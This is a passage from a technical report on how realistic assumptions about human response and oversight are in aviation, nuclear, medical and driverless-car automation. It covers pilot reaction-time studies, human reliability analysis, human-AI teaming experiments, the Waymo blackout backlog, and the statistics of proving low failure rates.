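The FAA has since changed the process around the figure, but it is less clear whether it has changed the figure itself. The NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the agency, including that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could cause and that the FAA develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Congress then added a provision to the U.S. Code (2020) that requires manufacturers of new and modified airliners with at least 30 seats to show that they have used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical evidence. The provision takes effect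 only after the FAA has issued regulations following an expert review.

A broader rule from the FAA (2024) took effect in September 2024 and standardised the criteria for safety assessments of large aircraft. Under the advisory circular from the same year, analysts may still assume, within limits, that the crew will respond correctly. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA is also bringing airline pilots with varied experience into the evaluations it uses to set training requirements. This should make the evaluations more realistic, but they concern training and can come too late to change the design.

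*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, called for a method of demonstrating realistic response times and noted that a regulation on out-of-trim flight still prescribed three seconds. GAMA (2024) published a method for predicting flight-crew errors. These proposals are useful, though manufacturers have a commercial interest in methods that don't force expensive redesigns.

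### Measured response times

Few measurements have been published. Manufacturers collect some during development but usually keep them secret, according to *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024).

The closest evidence on the four-second allowance comes from simulator studies in the early 1980s of alerts that require immediate action. Pilots took two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to start doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to 11 seconds, at least twice the usual allowance. Deciding took the longest, so a louder alarm would save little time, but one that tells the pilot what to do might save more.

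Collision-avoidance systems order the pilot to climb or descend. In an early simulator study, pilots took between one and seven seconds to respond. With a later prototype, pilots heard a preliminary warning 40 seconds before the order and faced several orders in the same session, and their average response time was under two seconds. They took longer than normal when the system reversed an order, for example from a descent to a climb. Under the FAA's model of the system, pilots are expected to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

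Pilots comply less well in service than these results suggest. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that, in radar data from the Boston area, only 13% of responses to a climb order were as quick and strong as the system assumed. In another 63%, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to climb, so these may not all be errors. But a designer who relied on the simulator times would greatly overestimate how well pilots respond.

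Surprise has a large effect on how well pilots respond to emergencies. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events, including a stall and a sudden change of wind. The pilots faced each event both as they knew it from training and in a less predictable form. They responded appropriately and similarly when they knew what to expect, but their responses to unexpected events were less appropriate and varied greatly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that even the responses to expected events took substantially longer than the FAA's guidance allows.

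In another simulator experiment, described by Cardosi and colleagues, air traffic control told 16 pilots to speed up and descend. The automation levelled the aircraft instead, to keep it from flying too fast. Only seven worked out what was happening and reduced speed, after an average of 18 seconds. When the display showed that the pilot's instruction conflicted with the automation, every pilot responded correctly and sooner. The sample was small, and the pilots' experience with automation ranged from 15 to 700 hours. Still, the result suggests that explaining what the automation is doing can help more than giving the pilot extra time.

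Private pilots may respond even more slowly than airline crews. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that several FAA studies found private pilots could take many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. The emergency-landing function is for small aircraft that these pilots often fly alone, so its developer can't safely use airline crews' response times.

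Car drivers seem quicker at first sight, but their takeover times vary widely. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to about 20 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't looking at something else or holding a device, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency, some took about two seconds and others more than 25.

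These studies usually time the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or the brake. Someone can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know which lane is free, so the short average is a poor estimate of how long drivers need before they can drive safely again.

Apart from the Boston data, all these times come from simulators or experiments. Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator results as the best case, because fatigue, workload and many other factors can make people slower in real operations. They also warn against applying results from one group of pilots to all pilots. A developer can use the published figures to reject an implausible assumption but still needs to measure responses to its own system.

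### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, over the Atlantic at night. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot who took over pulled the nose up, and within about a minute the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

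The autopilot handed control back at a very bad moment. It disconnected because the sensors were unreliable, and the pilots then had to fly with the same sensors and without some of the software protection that normally prevents a stall. Sherry and Bashatah point out that the aircraft was flying high, where the range of safe speeds is narrow, and in a storm. The NTSB reports that French investigators concluded the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked sensors or find the right procedure from the stream of failure messages. The NTSB saw a similarity to the 737 MAX, where one fault also produced several alerts and none of them showed the pilots what to do first.

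Airbus had a good reason to make the autopilot disconnect, because automation that keeps following false readings can itself cause an accident, as the false spikes on Qantas Flight 72 showed. But automation that can no longer do the whole job can sometimes still do part of it. If the emergency-landing function lost its airspeed reading after the pilot had woken up, it could hold a nose angle and engine power that keep the aircraft roughly level, then tell the pilot which sensor had failed and wait for an answer before handing over.

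The crew of Flight 447 also had more time than the crew in the 10-second example. They had about a minute before the stall and some time after it in which they could have recovered, but they never recognised the stall. A comparison of times has to include people who never find the right response. If their share is *w*, then

probability of failure = w + (1 − w) × probability of finishing too late

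If 5% of pilots never understand the problem, the failure rate can't fall below 5%, however much time they have. In the experiment with the unexpected levelling, nine of the 16 pilots didn't respond correctly, so *w*, the share who never understand, might have been as high as 56%. Averaging the response times of the seven who succeeded would leave out the main danger, which is that a pilot doesn't respond correctly at all.

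### Predicting how operators will perform

Unlike the FAA, analysts of nuclear power plants routinely put probabilities on people's errors, using methods known as *human reliability analysis*.

Analysts start with an action that the plant's safety depends on, such as starting a pump after the normal water supply fails. They use a computer model of the plant to calculate how much time operators have before the reactor core is damaged. They then check whether operators would have a clear indication, a procedure, enough staff and access to the equipment. If any of these is missing, or if the action takes longer than the time available, they assume the action will fail. Otherwise, they separately estimate the chance that operators misjudge the situation and the chance that operators carry out the right action badly. The analysts also consider whether one mistake makes the next more likely, as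 it would if the whole crew shared a wrong diagnosis.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains a well-known curve for diagnosis. It gives a control-room crew a 10% chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event within ten minutes, 1% within 20 minutes and 0.1% within 30. Within one minute, the chance of failure is 100%, so an analyst who followed the curve would give no credit for a diagnosis in that time. The curve rests largely on expert judgement and isn't meant for cockpits, where some failures are much easier to recognise.

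A later method, SPAR-H, adjusts for stress and time pressure with multipliers. Its starting value for a failed diagnosis is 0.01. Barely adequate time multiplies this by ten, extreme stress by five, and a highly complex situation by another five. Multiplying all of these would give 2.5, which can't be a probability, so the method uses a correction when three or more bad conditions occur together:

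(0.01 × 250) / (0.01 × 249 + 1) ≈ 0.72

Unlike a fixed allowance of four seconds, the calculation treats the operator's state as part of the risk. But the multipliers are rough, and a small change in an analyst's judgement can change the result severalfold. If the analyst considers the time adequate instead of barely adequate, the factor of ten is removed. Only two bad conditions then remain, so the correction no longer applies and the result is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25.

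In a large international study, teams of analysts made such predictions for 14 crews of licensed operators, and researchers compared the predictions with how the crews handled simulated accidents at the Halden research centre in Norway. One accident was a leak between the radioactive and the clean water circuits. In the basic version, nearly all the crews isolated the leak in time. In the harder version, another fault hid the usual radiation signals, and half the crews failed to isolate the leak in time.

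The analysts could often say which tasks would be harder and why, but their probability estimates were less accurate. Different methods gave very different failure probabilities for the same task, and many were too low for the hardest tasks. The study had only 14 crews, so it couldn't test small probabilities and provides no support for a prediction of one failure in 1,000. A later American study found that teams of analysts could disagree even when they used the same method.

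Some nuclear regulators avoid much of the problem with a simple rule. In Germany, for example, designers of safety systems generally can't rely on operators for the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, so they have to automate the urgent actions. Such a long period wouldn't make sense in an aircraft, but a regulator could refuse to let designers rely on an unpractised response within, say, 20 seconds. This would be cruder than estimating the probability that a person responds in time, but harder to manipulate.

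Sherry and Bashatah suggest that, before anyone builds a trial, analysts use a computer to estimate how long a procedure takes. They divide the procedure into steps and give each one a range of times. A step takes longer if its cue is out of view, hidden in clutter or ambiguous, or if people rarely perform it. A simulation then draws times at random and counts how often the total exceeds the time available. Sherry and Bashatah tried a language model, Claude, on several parts of this work, starting with turning a user manual into steps. They found that the steps lacked triggers and so didn't specify when the operator had to take over, which is useful to learn early. But the simulation can be no more accurate than the times it uses, and it can't include confusion that the analyst didn't expect. Developers should use it to find weak procedures, then measure how long real people take.

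### Rules for a fair trial

Participants should resemble the people who will use the system. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum hours required and others with more than 3,000. Test pilots who helped design the system or plan the trial should not take part. For the emergency-landing function, most participants should be private pilots who fly alone, including some who fly only a few times a year.

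Pilots also shouldn't know what is coming. GAMA warns that training which dwells on one alert can lead pilots to expect that failure in the trial. Anyone who enters a simulator for a safety test will expect something to go wrong, so the developer could present the session as a test of a new map display and let the first 40 minutes pass normally. Different pilots should face different failures, in case they talk to each other. Pilots should consent beforehand to the possibility of unannounced events, and the developer should explain everything afterwards. GAMA adds that repeated demanding failures can tire pilots, damage their confidence or teach them habits that are wrong for their usual aircraft.

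The simulator should reproduce the original fault and every alarm it causes. For example, if a false pressure reading triggers the function's question, the pilot should also hear the cabin-pressure alarm and have to decide whether to put on an oxygen mask. Reproducing only the question would repeat the mistake in Boeing's test. With a learned system, some trials should also include the wrong outputs it is likely to produce, since these can mislead the person meant to catch them.

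Analysts should report the first exposure separately, because only that one is a real surprise. Suppose 20 pilots each face the same malfunction five times. Eight fail on the first attempt, and there are four failures in the remaining 80 attempts. The combined failure rate is 12%, but the first-attempt rate of 40% is the relevant one for a pilot who meets the problem for the first time in service. The later attempts are still useful for showing how much practice helps.

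Before the trial, the developer and the assessor should agree on what counts as a correct response and how long pilots have to make it. A wrong response or no response counts as a failure. The report should give every response time, since an average can hide how slow the slowest pilots were.

Even a fair trial would need about 3,000 people, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 will fail. GAMA recommends three to five crews for certification tests. At the same confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% if five crews all succeed, or 7% if 40 pilots do. Tests with three to five crews can reveal a confusing display or show that a four-second assumption is wrong, but they can't show that people are a reliable safeguard.

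A developer can rarely test 3,000 people on their first exposure to the function, so the design needs a wide time margin. If the slowest of 40 private pilots took 25 seconds to answer the function's question correctly, a 60-second limit would look reasonable but still be unproven. If several took 50 seconds, the developer should simplify the answer or make the function's first actions so mild that a late response does no harm. If neither is possible, the assessor should classify the failure as though nobody will step in.

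## Measuring people and AI together under high workload

Even a person who responds in time can respond badly if the AI has misled them about the problem. This matters most under high workload, when people keep working while automation advises them or takes over some of their tasks. The assessor needs to know whether the person and the AI together do better than the person would alone.

### Why separate scores don't predict the joint result

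Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person in 80, and their errors are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The joint result depends on the 26 cases in which they disagree. A person who always recognises the better answer will get 98 cases right. One who always picks the worse answer will get 72, fewer than either would alone. In general,

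cases right = 72 + 18a + 8r

where *a* is the chance that the person accepts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and *r* is the chance that they keep their own when only they are right. Testing the AI and the person separately measures neither.

Workload can change both values. A person with time to check might have *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, and get 92 cases right. In a hurry, the same person might accept nearly everything, with *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.1, and get 89.9 right. The person would then add nothing to the result, because the AI gets 90 right by itself.

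*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses with two chatbots, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, at picking out critically ill patients. The nurses found only 37.2% of the critical patients, but just 2% of the patients they flagged were not critical. Grok 3 found 97.7%, but 63% of the patients it flagged were not critical. Nurses who used Grok 3 might find nearly all the critical patients, or they might start ignoring it after a few false alarms, as fighter pilots did with ground-collision warnings. The paper scores nurses and chatbots separately, so its results can't show which would happen.

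Combining the answers by formula doesn't necessarily help either. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, a model was 86.7% accurate at predicting which emergency patients a hospital would admit. Adding the nurses' predictions as votes gave 86.2%.

### Automation bias and lost skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for evidence against it. It lowers *r* in the formula. Following the AI may be sensible if it is usually right and checking it would take a minute that another patient needs, so telling busy people to stay alert is unlikely to solve the problem.

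*Loss of practised skill* is slower. People get worse at tasks that automation does for them, and a one-day trial won't reveal it.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, connected the two problems in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

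People are poorly suited to monitoring automation and to taking over from it. They can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. If the computer decides faster than they can, or uses more information, they can't check its decisions as it makes them. Taking over requires practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, and automation takes away the work that provides both. Operators also have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

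Simulators can replace some of the lost practice but, as she pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. In a 2025 NASA paper, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues add that people are poor monitors when they are passive, but not necessarily in general. A designer can give them something active to do.

The same paper cites a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. These incidents show that pilots sometimes need skills that no procedure can replace, but not how often pilots fail, since the review covers only successes.

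Bainbridge's argument hardly applies to an emergency-landing function that acts only when the pilot is unconscious. It would apply more if the function also helped with difficult approaches, because pilots would then fly fewer of those by hand.

### How misleading predictions affected nurses

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how good and bad predictions affect people's judgement. Their participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's help varied between four conditions:

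- no AI
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who were emergencies than about those who were not. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that they did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI, so a drop of 100% presumably means that they could no longer tell the two apart. A larger drop means that they were more concerned about the wrong patients.

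Lack of ability doesn't explain this. Without the algorithm, participants easily handled some cases on which it performed poorly, but they misjudged those cases too when they saw its misleading prediction. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted didn't support it. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. A less prominent display might have done less harm, but the result is a reason not to rely on explanations to correct automation bias.

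Averaging performance across all cases would hide the problem. Suppose the AI gives its best predictions in 90% of cases and its worst in 10%. Using the middle of each range, participants would do about 43% better overall (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108), even though they could not tell who was in danger in one case out of ten.

The researchers propose requiring evaluators to measure people and AI together, and to use a range of challenging cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly, with separate results for each. They have an interest in this approach's success because they have promoted it since 2020 and are developing software for it, but the size of the effect supports their proposal.

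The study's main limitation is that it varied the AI's help but not the workload, so it doesn't show whether a misleading prediction does more harm when three patients are getting worse at once. Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects against misleading predictions. The researchers say, however, that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Participants couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and ten cases gave them little chance to learn the tool's weaknesses. The AI also only advised them and didn't act on its own.

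### Where AI support helped

Some studies found a clear benefit from AI assistance. In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* (2023), 20 emergency physicians each reviewed 100 cases and estimated how likely the patient was to have bacteria in the blood, before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Their score was the chance that an infected patient would get a higher estimate than an uninfected one, where 0.5 is guessing. It rose from 0.639 to 0.703, and the share of infections they caught rose from 84% to 90%.

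The physicians improved but still did worse than the AI alone, which scored 0.770. An average score doesn't show whether physicians or the AI do better when the AI's estimate is badly wrong, so a hospital would need more evidence before using that estimate directly. Having physicians make their own estimates first may also have helped, because they may then be less likely to copy the AI's. In a crowded emergency department, they might not have time to do this.

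A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women tested how well radiologists and AI work together. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk, and only one radiologist read most of them. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, with hardly any more false alarms. Because radiologists made the decisions in both groups, the result includes any harm from automation bias. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory study of ten cases, but the trial didn't test urgent decisions, such as how to treat a failing heart.

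There is less evidence on AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of 13 reports, found only two that evaluated live work by nurses and AI. The evidence did not establish that such systems reduce nurses' work over a complete episode of care.

### Automation that switches on when workload rises

Another approach, *adaptive automation*, gives a person help only when they are overloaded and leaves the work to them the rest of the time. This could partly address Bainbridge's concern, because people would keep practising.

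Laboratory results are fairly encouraging. Wilson and Russell, whose neural network estimated workload from body signals, used the same approach in 2007 to switch on help for people controlling simulated uncrewed aircraft. Participants did better than they did with no help or with help at random times. The second comparison shows that the timing was useful, not just the help itself. Setting the threshold for each person worked better than using a group average.

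Which part of a task is automated also matters. David Kaber and colleagues (2005) gave 40 people a simulated air traffic control task and automated different parts of it when their workload rose. Adaptive automation was better than fully manual control. People adapted better when the automation carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. The difference was clearest when they returned to manual control, perhaps because people whose analysis or decisions had been automated then had to reconstruct the reasoning.

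When the division of work between a person and an automated system changes, the person has to notice the change, stop or resume a task, and find out what happened in the meantime. In 1992, James Ballas, Constance Heitmeyer and Manuel Perez tested cockpit displays for automation that switches on and off. Letting people act directly on the objects shown on the screen made the return to manual control smoother, but it could interfere with another task they were doing.

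Suppose automation saves a pilot ten seconds of attention per minute, and each switch on or off takes 15 seconds of attention. Switching on and off again takes 30 seconds, so the automation has to stay on for more than three minutes to save any attention overall. If the workload estimate hovers around the threshold and the automation switches on or off every two minutes, it makes the pilot busier. The 15 seconds for switching on also come when the pilot can least spare them. Switching on earlier would avoid this but produce more unneeded interventions.

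Switching a task back to manual control can also help people notice automation failures. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and they missed many of the automation's failures. After doing the engine task by hand for ten minutes, they noticed significantly more. A designer could schedule such manual periods for quiet parts of a flight.

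All these experiments used simulated tasks and conventional automation. They support trying adaptive automation, but they don't show that a learned system should take tasks from an overloaded pilot during a real emergency.

### A test that crosses workload with AI quality

Suppose the emergency-landing function also recommends an airport to a conscious pilot who has to divert. A good recommendation is the best available runway, a mediocre one is usable but farther away than necessary, and a misleading one is a closed runway that the display shows as open. The developer tests each type, along with a group without AI, under low and high workload. The table gives invented results for the share of pilots who choose a safe airport in time.

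| | No AI | Good AI | Mediocre AI | Misleading AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 90% | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| High workload | 60% | 88% | 66% | 25% |

The assessor should compare each result with AI to the result without AI at the same workload. Under high workload, good advice adds 28 percentage points and misleading advice takes away 35. Comparing a busy pilot who has good advice with an unhurried pilot who has none would make the AI look useless.

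Next, the assessor should check whether workload changes how much harm misleading advice does. Such advice lowers scores by ten points under low workload and 35 under high workload, so a test run only under low workload would miss most of the harm. The developer should also score the AI alone on the same cases. If pilots with the AI do worse than the AI alone, they are probably rejecting good advice. If they do no better than the AI when it is wrong, they are not catching its errors.

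The overall benefit depends on how often each kind of advice occurs. If 80% of the advice is good, 15% mediocre and 5% misleading, about 82% of busy pilots choose safely, compared with 60% without AI. If the emergency corrupts the function's inputs in 35% of cases, as in the earlier example, and the advice in those cases is misleading, the benefit is much smaller. With 50% of the advice good overall and 15% mediocre, 63% of busy pilots choose safely, only slightly more than without AI.

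The developer also has to make sure that the high-workload condition is demanding. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested an assistant in what they described as an exploratory study. Ten pilots each supervised four simulated drones over a wildfire. In the simple scenario one drone's battery drained too quickly, and in the complex one bad weather affected all four drones. The pilots rated their workload as low in both, and the assistant made no significant difference to their performance. With so few pilots and such low workload, the study couldn't show whether the assistant would help an overloaded operator.

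Some pilots seemed to prefer having the assistant, but preference is a poor measure of performance. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

Misleading advice should be rare within each session, because pilots who get it every third time will quickly stop trusting the AI. The test therefore needs many pilots, which makes it expensive. With 320 pilots, 40 in each of the eight groups, the 35-point harm under high workload has a margin of error of about 20 points. The 25-point difference between the harm under high and low workload has a margin of error of about 25 points, so a test of that size could easily miss it. If the budget is small, the developer should drop the mediocre condition before dropping misleading advice under high workload.

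To test adaptive automation, the developer should add comparison groups in which the automation is always on or switches on at random times. The developer should also report results for the minute after each switch separately, because good performance later can hide a dangerous lapse in that minute.

### One team watching many systems

People may also supervise dozens of machines that send requests for help only occasionally. The workload then depends on how many requests arrive at once, and the assessor can treat them as a queue.

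Suppose ten staff each clear one request a minute. If four requests arrive per minute at random, fewer than 1% have to wait. At nine a minute about two thirds wait, but typically for only about a minute. Above ten, the queue keeps growing:

number waiting = (arrivals per minute − requests cleared per minute) × minutes

When 20 requests arrive each minute, 300 are waiting after half an hour, and a new one waits 30 minutes. If arrivals then fall back to four a minute, the staff need another 50 minutes to clear the queue.

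Average demand is therefore a poor guide to staffing. Requests from different machines are usually unrelated and spread out over time, but a storm or a power cut can trigger requests from many machines at once. This is another common-cause failure, and it disables human supervision.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

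The company (Waymo, 2026) and the city (SFMTA, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026) later gave the state regulator more detailed accounts.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Signals fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | A Waymo car blocks traffic as firefighters arrive at the substation | SFMTA |
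| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests greatly exceed the usual number and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars | SFMTA |

The timing fits the queue model fairly well. The remote staff apparently coped for about five hours and then fell behind quickly, as the model predicts will happen once demand exceeds capacity. Problems continued after the suspension, which could mean that a backlog had to clear. But some people may also have reported incidents late, and the cars still had to get off congested streets. Traffic was blocked at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge, so the queue can't explain every problem.

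The few published numbers fit the simple model less well. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 7,000 crossings had happened before the suspension and each had produced one request, about 20 requests would have arrived per minute. Seventy operators each handling one request a minute could easily have kept up. So the requests may have been concentrated after 5 p.m., each may have taken several minutes, or far fewer than 70 operators may have been available. The simple model also leaves out the possibility that stopped cars blocked other Waymo cars, which then asked for help too and made the queue grow faster.

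Waymo hasn't published the request rate, the waiting times or the number of staff on duty that evening. In January it withheld even the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 cars had operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at dark signals. That is about two stops per car, though SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED both describe it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but this figure doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a 40-minute one.

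The city's emergency dispatchers faced a second queue when they called Waymo's hotline for first responders. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted five minutes on average, but one took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo had some warning, because dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response through the hotline in June 2025. A state law gave operators until July 2026 to ensure that first responders could reach a person within 30 seconds.

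Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars could cross dark signals, but making them wait in the road for an answer was also a design decision. Waymo says the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so an assessor should recalculate the queue whenever a fleet grows.

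Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. In the example with ten staff, cutting requests from 20 a minute to eight would prevent the backlog without hiring. But the requests also let remote workers check the cars' judgement. Removing them is reasonable only if the workers almost always agreed with the car, and Waymo could show whether they did by publishing how often they disagreed.

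A developer of the emergency-landing function would have the same problem if one ground supervisor watched many aircraft. A regional loss of satellite navigation could cause every aircraft to send the supervisor a request within a minute. The developer should simulate that surge with real supervisors and test what each aircraft does if nobody answers.

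## Testing for conditions that rarely occur

Neither a regional loss of satellite navigation nor a stroke in a lone pilot is likely to happen during a test programme, so developers have to create such conditions, mostly in simulators. The assessor then has to decide how much the results prove, which depends first on the number of trials or flight hours.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that the emergency-landing function succeeds at least 97% of the time, as assumed earlier. The developer runs *n* independent trials, and all of them succeed. If the true success rate were only 97%, the chance of this would be 0.97ⁿ. The assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is at least 97% once that chance falls to 5%:

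n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 ≈ 98.4

The developer therefore needs 99 trials without a failure.

Unneeded interventions can happen at any moment, so the evidence for them comes in flight hours. If they occur at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when

T = −ln 0.05 / r ≈ 3 / r

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. One failure during the test doesn't disprove the claim, but it increases the evidence needed by more than half.

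| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 97% of interventions succeed | 99 trials | 157 trials |
| Fewer than 10 unneeded interventions per million hours | 300,000 hours | 474,000 hours |
| Fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

A thousand small aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year would collect 300,000 hours in one year, but they would need 10,000 years to collect 3 billion. Far fewer hours would support the more modest claim that the function does more good than harm. With the values used earlier, that claim is true if the function makes fewer than 55 unneeded interventions per million hours, and about 55,000 hours without one would show that.

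A function has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 99 trials without a failure, and at 99.9% the chance rises to 91%. A developer whose function fails may be tempted to make a small change and repeat the test, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A function that succeeds only 97% of the time has a 5% chance of passing once and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The assessor therefore needs to know about every attempt.

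The trials also have to be independent and representative of real emergencies. Ninety-nine approaches to the same runway on a calm day provide little more evidence than one. If the developer leaves out the 35% of emergencies that corrupt the function's inputs, the function could pass every trial and still land safely in only about 70% of real emergencies.

### Why testing can't support the strictest claims

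In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the strictest limits on failure rates. Software doesn't wear out, but it gives wrong answers to some inputs, and those inputs arrive unpredictably. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

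Developers may not reach the target any faster by fixing each bug they find and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

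Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistakes. If two versions instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing can therefore show that failures aren't independent, but it can't confirm independence at the level that the strictest limits require.

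Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objects that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case, but warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Butler and Finelli rule out only extreme claims, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that science can justify relatively modest ones.

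Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for software that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly in a test. At ten inputs a second, testing to their target would take more than a million years. If the software received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. They set this case aside because flight-control software has to process inputs constantly.

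The exception applies to the part of the emergency-landing function that chooses an airport, because it runs only after an emergency begins, which happens about once in a million flight hours. A limit of one fatal choice per billion flight hours therefore allows one in every 1,000 emergencies, and about 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a fatal choice would support that rate. The part that decides whether the pilot can still fly runs throughout every flight, so the exception doesn't reduce the testing it needs. This makes it much harder to prove that unneeded interventions are rare than to prove that needed ones succeed.

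### Importance sampling

Suppose the satellite signal fails during the final approach in one of every 10,000 automatic landings. A developer who simulates 10,000 random landings can expect to see this failure once, which isn't enough to measure how well the function handles it.

*Importance sampling* makes the condition more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If the signal fails in one run in ten, each of those runs gets a weight:

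weight = real probability / simulated probability = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 1/1,000

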